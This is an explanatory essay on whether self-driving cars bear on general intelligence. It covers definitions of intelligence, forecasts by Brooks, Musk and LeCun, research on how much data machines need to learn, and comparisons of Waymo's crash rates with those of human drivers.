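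No program can compute K exactly, either, so nobody can calculate the score of a car or a person. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. The formula therefore explains why one narrow skill is not general intelligence, but it cannot be used to measure how far a particular car falls short of a person.

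### Skill, and how efficiently a system learns it

A young child can do much less than an adult but picks up new things quickly. Legg and Hutter used this case to ask whether intelligence is present ability or the capacity to gain new abilities. Being able to deal with a hard problem immediately, they wrote, is a matter of experience and not of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) made that distinction the centre of his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In outline:

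intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts to learn, including anything its programmers built in. Experience is the information it receives while learning. The difficulty of generalising is high if the best solution to the training examples leaves out much of what the system needs for the test, and low if the test mostly repeats the training. Chollet's full formula also gives more weight to more valuable tasks and accounts for the different courses of training that could lead to the same skill.

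Suppose two cars with little built-in knowledge reach the same safety record in the same towns, one after a million miles of practice and the other after a billion. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first would be up to a thousand times more intelligent. Skill alone therefore doesn't measure intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs contests based on Chollet's ideas, points out that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself generalises. Block's lookup table is the extreme case, because it has perfect skill and never needs to generalise.

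Applying the definition to Waymo would mean counting the car's maps as priors and its recorded and simulated journeys as experience, and including Gemini's general training in the denominator too. Outsiders don't have these figures in any usable form, so they can't turn the car's driving record into a Chollet score. The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a similar argument to Chollet's when he says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, since he is talking about how quickly people learn to drive rather than how well they do it.

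Chollet used a Level 5 car as an example of "broad generalization", the ability to handle a whole class of tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee, without further human help. He ranked this above coping with new examples of a familiar problem but below the human ability to take on entirely new kinds of task. By his account, then, even a car that could drive anywhere would be less general than a person. A Level 4 taxi is harder to place. It meets unforeseen situations every day, but its makers choose its streets and remote staff sometimes help it.

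To test systems on unfamiliar problems, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and that memorisation does not help solve. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveyed the results and found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. This supports Chollet's view that a score can conceal large differences. But the survey measured efficiency by cost, and a system that is expensive to run may still have learned from little data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the puzzles may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle and not general intelligence. Chollet's definition can still be applied to other tasks, but someone has to choose them, much as Legg and Hutter had to choose a programming language.

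### No neutral way to weigh abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that this choice can never be neutral. They criticise the "linear model" of intelligence, which places all minds on a single scale, with narrow AI below people, human-level AI beside them and superintelligence above. They attribute the model to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, and build on an earlier critique by the philosopher Susan Schneider. Melanie Mitchell had made a similar criticism in a talk that *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises, saying that a common fallacy about AI is to assume that a chess computer's intelligence and a person's lie on one continuum.

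Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are very many kinds of goals and environments, intelligence has very many dimensions. To put a single number on it, someone would have to list the kinds of task, weight them, score the system on each and combine the results. If one scoring model gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different number.

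Suppose, for example, that a car scores 95 out of 100 for driving and 0 for chess, while a person scores 70 and 40. If both skills count equally, the person is ahead by 55 to 47.5. If driving counts for more than about 62 per cent of the total, the car is ahead. No ability, chess included, is the right one to weigh against driving, and a longer list of abilities only adds more weights to disagree about.

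One could avoid the problem by using people as the standard and giving the most weight to whatever they do well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this standard keeps shifting, since chess stopped counting as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. They also call it unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and machines could just as well be measured against them. Concluding that a driverless car lacks general intelligence because it can't play chess might be as unfair, they suggest, as a dolphin blaming people for their poor echolocation. They still accept that the car, like a chess program that can't find its way to city hall, is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

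They are also wary of leaving out the abilities that driving depends on. Working out the shapes and positions of things in a cluttered scene takes very complex processing and seems to show intelligence, but there is no obvious way to place it on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. A definition that ignores vision leaves out a large part of most people's thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

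Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to show "strange intelligence", with superhuman performance in some things, subhuman performance in others, and odd errors even where it is strong. They draw two conclusions about evidence:

1. Excellent performance on one task, or a small range of tasks, does not show that a system has broad abilities.
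2. A bizarre failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

The first conclusion applies to anyone who infers from a Tesla's well-timed braking that Tesla has built a generally intelligent machine. The second applies to anyone who sees a car make a mistake no person would make and concludes that it has no intelligence, though the mistake may still be a good reason not to ride in it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example is an image classifier that mislabels a picture after changes people can't see. They reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence against human intelligence.

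### What if abilities go together?

These conclusions would be much weaker if different abilities were strongly correlated. In people they are correlated to some extent, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor g. In the example above, the order of the car and the person depended on the weights only because each was better at one of the tasks. If the person had scored higher at both driving and chess, no choice of weights could have put the car ahead. So if abilities correlate strongly across a group of systems, most sensible weightings will rank the systems in much the same order, and success at one task will be evidence of ability at others.

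Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this. They say that a single scale would lose a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, so their case depends on the strength of those correlations, which could be measured. They argue that IQ tests, at best, track a wider set of abilities in one species. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and in their view this obviously doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness supports them. People who run well often swim and climb well too, but those correlations hold among human bodies in human surroundings, so we can't use them to infer whether a fast machine can climb.

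Nobody seems to have published a reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel that makes this objection. A good reply would compare many AI systems on many tasks. General-purpose models trained on very broad data might well be good at many things together, and then the rule against generalising from one test would be too strict for them. The objection is weak for a car with software trained only to drive. Such a car drives better than most people but can't play chess, so it is already a counterexample to the correlation.

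### Brooks's lower bound

Driving has also served as a milestone for forecasting when general intelligence will arrive. In May 2019 Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, used the slow progress of driverless cars to argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was much further off than many experts believed. His argument has this form:

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence would be able to drive a car.
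2. A machine that can drive a car anywhere a person can is at least 30 years away.
3. So human-level general intelligence is at least 30 years away.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because if every generally intelligent machine can drive, the first such machine cannot arrive before the first machine that can drive. Brooks called driving a "lower bound" on general intelligence, and thought it a very low one. Several readers thought he meant that cars could not drive themselves without general intelligence. He corrected them, saying he was claiming only that general intelligence includes the ability to drive, and was unsure whether driving requires general intelligence.

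A blind person has general intelligence and can't drive, so Brooks's first premise has to mean that the machine could drive if it had suitable sensors, controls and training. Even then, a general-purpose model can be too slow to drive, as Waymo's vision-language model is. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) invited readers to debate Chen and colleagues' claim that today's language models do. If the claim is true, either these models could drive with the right equipment or Brooks's first premise is false. Brooks could reply that a mind that can't learn to drive isn't human-level, but that would make driving part of the definition, and we could no longer learn anything from the premise about other kinds of intelligence.

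The second premise was weaker from the start. Brooks took the figure from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and had said that driverless cars would be integrated slowly onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". A reader replied with other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over decades. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. The reader seems to have been closer to right, because the quotations describe how long driverless cars would take to spread. People might need decades to replace their cars even if a perfect driverless car went on sale tomorrow. Brooks's argument depends on when the first capable machine arrives, and Urmson's figure doesn't give that date.

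Later events have also weakened it without refuting it. When Brooks wrote, every experimental vehicle on public roads carried a safety person. He set three conditions for a real driverless taxi: nobody on board to take over, a paying public that chooses the destination, and regular streets shared with human drivers. Waymo's service now meets all three. It doesn't go everywhere an ordinary taxi goes, which Brooks also wanted, and no company has a Level 5 car. He had expected early services to cover limited areas and to rely on cars stopping when they couldn't handle a situation. The Waymos that stopped during San Francisco's power cut fit that description quite well.

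The absence of Level 5 cars does not show that general intelligence has yet to arrive unless the cause is a lack of ability. Permits, cost and the speed of onboard computers also limit where driverless cars operate. If a Level 5 car went on sale next year, that would only remove one reason to think general intelligence is far away.

### Is driving "AI-complete"?

The claim that Brooks declined to make is known as "AI-completeness". A task is AI-complete if a machine would need general intelligence to do it, so that solving the task would amount to solving AI as a whole. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, a class of hard problems in which a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but they can only hypothesize that a task is AI-complete, and the record of such hypotheses is poor. Machine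 translation was once considered AI-complete, but language models now translate well, and people still argue over whether they have general intelligence.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has come close to calling driving AI-complete. According to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022), he said at the TED conference in April 2022 that to solve full self-driving "properly, you have to solve real-world AI". He argued that road networks are built for eyes and brains, which he called biological neural nets, so a computer needs cameras and artificial neural nets to use them. In a tweet quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, he made a weaker claim, that self-driving requires solving "a major part of real-world AI".

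If "real-world AI" means whatever a machine needs to drive using cameras, the claim is true only by definition. If it means something like human intelligence, the reason he gives doesn't support the claim. Handwriting is also designed for human eyes and brains, yet post offices have long had machines that read addresses without understanding letters. Because roads are designed for people, a car must extract the information people extract, such as the colour of a light or the intention of a cyclist. It doesn't follow that the car must do so as people do, or be able to do anything else.

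Waymo's taxis show that a machine can do a great deal of useful driving before anyone has settled whether it has solved real-world AI. They don't quite refute Musk, because he was talking about general self-driving, while the taxis operate within limits and use lidar and detailed maps.

Musk's other statements make this one hard to treat as a considered judgement. He told Fortune (2015) that self-driving was "a much easier problem than people think it is", and estimated that it would take thousands of people two years. Tesla North's *‘Solved’: Elon Musk Makes Bold Self-Driving Claim at Davos* (2026) reported that he called it solved in January 2026, when Tesla was still testing cars without supervision in Austin. If driving requires real-world AI and driving is solved, then real-world AI is solved too, but even enthusiasts would want more evidence for that than a self-driving taxi. Seven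 months before Musk called self-driving solved, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, had warned against believing that it was, according to Electrek (2025).

### The forecasts, and Moravec's paradox

Brooks's post and the comments under it preserve a good sample of earlier forecasts:

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | They did not |
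| 2016 | Musk: a Tesla will be able to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | None had done so by May 2019 |
| 2017 | Musk: people will be able to sleep safely in their Teslas in about two years | Tesla's software for owners is still Level 2 |
| 2019 | Musk: a million cars that need no attention from anyone by the next year | Tesla was still testing unsupervised taxis in January 2026 |
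| 2019 | Brooks: no Tesla taxis without a safety driver by the end of 2020 | Correct |
| 2019 | Urmson: tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years | Waymo had about 3,000 in February 2026 |

The sceptics' forecasts about driving were more accurate than those of Musk or Urmson. Musk had a commercial reason to be optimistic because he was selling cars, and Fortune (2024) reports that he shrugged off his missed forecasts when TED's Chris Anderson raised them in 2022. Urmson had no need to sell Teslas, but he was also too optimistic about the numbers.

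Forecasts of general intelligence that used driving as a yardstick are harder to score, since nobody agrees on what would count. In a survey of 18 experts, Brooks named the year 2200 for AGI. He later wished he had said 2300, and he thought the group's average of 2099 was wildly optimistic. Slow progress in driving did not mean slow progress elsewhere. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes AI as now superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. A few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In recent months AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

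None of this contradicts Brooks's first premise, because a machine can prove theorems without having general intelligence. But he also asked what the delay implied about AI as a threat to humanity "any time soon", and his argument does not answer that question. Even if it will be a long time before machines can do everything that people do, they may do a particular useful or dangerous thing sooner.

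Most people would have expected machines to drive before they could prove important theorems, since millions of people drive and hardly anyone can prove such a theorem. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Computers could already play respectable board games but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He argued that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing the work involved, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes effort. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a machine will need for it.

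The paradox fits the order in which these achievements arrived, but the two tasks also differ in how much mistakes matter. A mathematician can discard failed proofs, while a car's passengers are exposed to every driving mistake. Brooks told a reader who admired Tesla's motorway driving that good average performance doesn't show how a car will handle rare cases, and that the rare cases were what delayed deployment. If a mathematical system finds a correct proof on only 1 per cent of its independent attempts, and a reliable checker rejects the bad ones, its chance of having at least one good proof after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or about 99.996 per cent. If a car handles each junction correctly 99 per cent of the time, again independently, its chance of getting through 1,000 junctions without a mistake is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent.

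## Comparing how people and machines learn to drive

By Chollet's definition, a learner is more intelligent if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill, and a teenager seems to need far less than a driverless car. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made this comparison for years. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he estimated that a teenage beginner needs only about 20 hours of practice. The best driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, and still drove less reliably than people.

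Waymo's safety record has since undercut the last point, at least inside its operating area, but LeCun still makes the rest of the argument. In *World Models*, his slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI that passes the bar exam can't learn to drive in 20 hours, and where his Level 5 car was. In November, after Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy.

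LeCun thinks machines lack a world model that they can use to plan (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A teenager who has never driven on snow already knows that it is slippery and can work out that driving too fast will cause a skid. He thinks people pick up most of this knowledge in childhood, largely by watching, and that machines need so much practice because they start without it.

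LeCun's argument depends on the difference in how quickly people and machines learn to drive. The lack of a Level 5 car adds little to it, for the same reasons that weakened Brooks's argument.

### Predicting a scene without predicting its pixels

LeCun explained in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* why he thinks a machine won't learn about the world from video by predicting the next frame, though that is the obvious method. If you drop a bottle, you know that it will fall and perhaps splash, but you can't predict every droplet. A network that has to get every pixel right averages the possibilities, which produces a blur. If a cyclist might pass a van on either side, the average frame shows a faint cyclist on both sides, which is impossible.

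LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works roughly as follows:

1. One encoder turns a stretch of video, x, into a list of numbers, s_x. Another turns the next stretch, y, into s_y.
2. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. If the system is meant to act, the predictor also receives the action.
3. Training reduces the difference between the estimate and s_y. The encoders can drop details that are hard to predict and don't matter, such as the leaves on roadside trees, and keep the nearby cars.
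4. A further variable, z, can stand for whatever is still uncertain, such as which side the cyclist will choose. Changing z gives a different possible future.

The encoders can make every prediction perfect by outputting the same numbers for every scene, but those predictions are useless. Researchers call this collapse, and prevent it by also training the encoders to keep as much information about the video as possible.

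To plan, the system predicts the outcomes of several possible actions and picks the action with the lowest cost. The world model is one of six modules in LeCun's design. The other five handle perception and memory, propose actions, compute costs, and configure the system for the task. Meta AI acknowledged in 2022 that much of this still had to be worked out, including how to train some modules.

LeCun also says in his slides that a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator, so he would not accept Waymo's scene generator as the missing world model.

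### What the approach has achieved

LeCun's slides present V-JEPA 2 as a basis for robot planning. His former colleagues at Meta trained the model on a million hours of video and reported in 2025 that fewer than 62 further hours of robot video were enough for it to plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen in training. That is impressively little robot video, but the initial million hours is more than 11 times the waking life of a 17-year-old, so the approach had not matched people at learning from observation either.

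The most direct test on driving is by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, with LeCun as a co-author. They trained a predictor on either 10 or 70 hours of recorded driving, which is close to what a learner gets, though they took their image encoder ready-trained from a general-purpose vision system. For each test scene the system received two seconds of video from a front camera, plus the real picture from four seconds later as its goal. It considered 256 possible paths, predicted the scene at the end of each, and chose the path i that minimised

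‖z_goal − ẑ_i‖²

Here z_goal is the representation of the real future picture and ẑ_i is the predicted representation for path i. Over 12,146 scenes with goals about 20 metres away, the version trained on 70 hours finished an average of 4.0 metres from where the human driver had been. Most of the error was along the road, with only 1.1 metres across it, so the system was more accurate in direction than in speed. Searching 8,192 paths cut the error to 2.8 metres, but planning four seconds of driving then took 18 seconds on a data-centre chip.

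The experiment tests prediction and not the whole job of driving, because it gives the system a photograph of where the car will be in four seconds, which no car on a real road has. On NAVSIMv2, a benchmark that scores short plans for safety and driving quality, the system got 67.3 out of 100, or 72.9 with the longer search. A network that imitates human drivers scored 85.4 when it reused part of the system, and 80.2 without the earlier training. A rival system that combines JEPA-style prediction with imitation scored 91.7.

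Prediction appears to help, but the better scores still involve copying people. A good score also doesn't show that a system looks ahead while driving. *DA-WAM* (2026) notes that another high-scoring system, Latent-WAM, learns by predicting the future but discards that part of the network when driving. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) still uses its prediction while driving, to look up a suitable path.

### Counting the hours

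A 17-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has spent about 87,000 hours seeing and moving. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 200 million miles takes 10 million hours, which is 500,000 times LeCun's figure of 20 hours of practice but only 115 times the teenager's waking hours. For 271 million miles, the time would be 13.6 million hours, or 680,000 times the practice and 156 times the waking hours.

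LeCun acknowledges that a teenager learning to drive draws on years of earlier experience. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for a total of 16,000 hours and has received about as many bytes through the optic nerves as a large language model gets from its training text. He complains that machines can't yet use such experience to learn quickly.

Neither ratio is a fair comparison, however. Waymo's cars were already driving with nobody at the wheel at the start of those 200 million miles, so the total counts only miles driven after the software had learned to drive. Waymo has used some of those miles for further training, but the total leaves out recordings of human drivers, Gemini's general training and tens of billions of simulated miles. Twenty billion simulated miles at the same speed would take a billion hours, or about 11,500 childhoods.

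The human total of waking hours also leaves out evolution, which shaped the child's brain for seeing and moving long before birth. Each person has to learn to drive separately, whereas Waymo can copy its software into every car. A million teenagers together need 20 million hours of practice, twice the driverless total.

### What 20 hours of practice produces

LeCun's slides give no source for the 20 hours, and licensing rules suggest the figure is too low. Many American states require about 50 hours of supervised practice before a teenager can drive alone, and New South Wales in Australia requires 120 from most learners under 25. These are legal minimums and don't measure how fast people learn. Using 120 hours would still only reduce the ratio from 500,000 to about 83,000.

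The standard a learner reaches matters more than how quickly they learn. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reports that drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. The risk is especially high in the first months after getting a licence. Youth accounts for some of this, since a 16-year-old would probably take more risks than a 40-year-old with equally little practice. But nobody thinks 20 hours of practice makes a driver as safe as the average adult, let alone as safe as Waymo says its cars are.

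Most adult drivers have had far more practice than a new licence holder. Someone who drives for an hour a day has 3,650 hours after ten years, and experienced drivers like this account for much of the human average that Waymo claims to beat by a wide margin. We don't know how many hours a typical person would need to reach Waymo's level, or whether practice alone would ever be enough. It would be fairer to measure how much data a machine needs to drive only as well as a new licence holder. Companies have little reason to find out, because they couldn't put such a car on the road.

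This weakens the 20-hour figure more than it weakens LeCun's point about snow, because a novice may crash too often and still cope sensibly with many things nobody taught her.

### Is the gap in data efficiency real?

In June 2026 a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that most of the gap comes from an unfair comparison. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes the teenager's 30 or so hours as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of "pretraining". A network that starts from random numbers has to learn what objects are as well as how to drive.

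The post's best evidence that background knowledge matters comes from an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018). People played a simple video game in which the researchers disguised familiar cues, so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and objects were hard to pick out. Completion time rose from under two minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising what worked. The players' ability to learn hadn't changed, so much of their usual speed must have come from what they already knew about the world.

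Machines can also learn quickly in small worlds such as games. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and plans with it. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score beat the human average, but it beat the human score on only 15 of them and did very badly at some that required long exploration. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It needed the players' key presses for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what actions do. This supports LeCun's belief in learning mainly by watching, but Dreamer 4 is a video model, so its success also counts somewhat against his claim that video generation is the wrong route.

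The post also attributes the difference to the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's current hardware has room for perhaps 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while a brain has about 150 trillion synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is nearly 5,000 times larger, and larger networks generally need less data.

Another LessWrong discussion, *Scaling hypothesis 2: are humans just more over parameterized*, replies that size can't explain enough. For language models, even an infinitely large network would need only about ten times less data, against a gap of between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The calculation uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

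error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If N is infinite, the middle term is zero, so the network can reach the same error with less data. If the original network had the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the infinite network needs less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is about 8.5 with the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

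But the network in a car has to be small enough to fit in the car, and its makers compensate with enormous amounts of data, so it isn't balanced in this way. Suppose its small size causes nine times as much of the error as its limited data does. Removing the middle term, the error from size, would then cut the data needed by a factor of 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700. So size could explain much more of the gap for cars than for chatbots if driving follows a similar formula, which the post assumes without showing.

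The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose views the post discusses, agreed in the comments that comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's training data is "apples-and-oranges". He proposed a better test, in which a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then get 30 hours in a real car. He argued that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, someone would already have taken this route, which is much easier.

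The post's author replied that the necessary network might be too big for a car, but conceded that some ideas were still missing. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. If that means driving round the clock, it is 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times LeCun's figure. Byrnes's argument seems stronger, because even this optimistic forecast leaves a large gap in practice time, although one far smaller than 500,000.

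He is less persuasive on the importance of sensory experience. People born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests to him that large amounts of visual data don't explain human intelligence. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same objection. This is a good objection to explanations of general intelligence, but driving depends on vision, and a teenager's years of looking at moving things are directly relevant to it.

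### New cities, and cars with no driving lessons

Recent experiments have tried to reduce how much human driving a machine has to copy. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a system that copies none. Its developers first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, giving it the exact positions of other road users. They then trained a camera-only "student" on the teacher's driving. The student scored 95.3 on one benchmark of short driving plans, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8. This shows that a machine can do well on such a test without human examples, but not that it learns quickly. Even if the simulations ran no faster than real time, one hour in all 196,608 worlds would provide more than 22 years of practice.

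Driving in a new city tests how much earlier learning carries over. *CityGen* (2026) reports that driving systems often perform much worse after such a move. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took software that had learned by imitation in Boston and tested it in simulated scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal 42 per cent of the time. The researchers then built a practice simulator from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, and let copies of the software drive among one another. They rewarded the software for reaching its destination and penalised it for crashing or leaving the road. After this training, which used no recordings of Singapore's drivers, its success rate rose to over 90 per cent.

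The scenes lasted only nine seconds, and the software didn't have to interpret camera images. Still, it could evidently reuse much of what it had learned in Boston once it had practised on the new map. The same researchers note that the British company Wayve can enter cities similar to those in its training data without new recordings but needs them where traffic is distinctly different. An American visiting Singapore also has to adjust to driving on the left, but can do so without 25,600 practice scenarios.

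The nearest thing to Byrnes's test is *DrivingBench*, in which Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let four general-purpose AI models control the steering, accelerator and brakes of a real Toyota Corolla. The car drove on a course marked with cones in a car park, with a person ready to brake. *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) reported that the models had no prior training data. This presumably means none for this task, since their training text must have included a great deal about driving. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could learn from its mistakes.

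OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 per cent of the way round the course on its first attempt and finished on its second. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 9 per cent to 45 per cent over three attempts, while the other two models never got past 11 per cent. With so few attempts, luck may explain some of the improvement. But a model with broad training got a real car round a simple course after one failed try, which is the kind of quick learning that LeCun says machines lack. The successful run took 5 minutes and 22 seconds to cover 135 metres, an average of just under 1 mile an hour, with no other traffic moving while the model chose its next command.

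## Crash statistics: how driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's cars now crash much less often than human drivers on the ordinary city streets where they operate. Researchers outside the company confirmed this in July 2026. There is much less evidence on deaths, and other companies publish too little data for outsiders to calculate comparable crash rates.

### The Insurance Institute's study

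Waymo's own researchers produced much of the earlier evidence, so a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety carries extra weight, although it still relies on Waymo's count of its own miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to deal with differences in what companies and human drivers report. A federal order has required American operators to report crashes since 2021, and until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage, and they fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries.

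The researchers made the two sets of records comparable as follows:

1. They took the company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, with the software switched off, or that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. With two unusable reports also gone, 736 remained.
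3. They read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, which together make 22 per cent.
4. They treated "maybe" as "yes", kept the crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver, and divided by Waymo's mileage.
5. For people, they divided police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years by federal estimates of mileage. They left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet go.

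Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, and human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
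| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called Austin the exception, but that result depends on two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 per cent below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own figures, has had 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

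The researchers' judgements about what a reasonable person would report are subjective, but they were at least consistent with police involvement. According to federal records, there was some police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes the researchers had marked "yes", 42 per cent of the "maybes" and 16 per cent of the rest.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often per mile than people did. That figure comes from only two crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 63 to 98 per cent. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found a similar pattern by comparing the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage data. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

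Abrupt braking that makes other drivers run into Waymos doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Teoh and colleagues found that people also hit Waymos from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than they hit one another. The interval for that figure runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, so it doesn't prove that Waymos are easier to follow, but it gives no sign that they are harder to follow.

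### Waymo's own figures, and how it builds the human benchmark

In September 2026 Waymo updated its public data page to cover 271.3 million miles, driven up to the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. This is 82 per cent lower, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent below the benchmark, and those in which any vehicle's airbag went off were 82 per cent below it.

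Nobody can look up the human figure of 3.77. Waymo builds it in stages:

1. It takes police records and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo that hits someone after 100 miles has done just as badly, so counting crashes on the human side would make people look twice as safe as they are.
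3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense districts than in quiet ones.
4. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent that people don't report to the police.

Leaving out the last step lowers the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), but Waymo's rate is still 74 per cent below that.

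The choice of streets can matter much more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo concentrated on the streets its taxis use. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because anyone who drives downtown all day faces more hazards. But its result depends on a model of how risk varies from place to place, and the benchmark changes when the taxis' routes change. The San Francisco figure was 7.25 in Waymo's previous release, three months earlier.

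According to Waymo's numbers, its cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers do. The reduction is 76 per cent according to the Institute's numbers. Both reductions are large, but the difference between them is a reason not to take any single percentage too literally.

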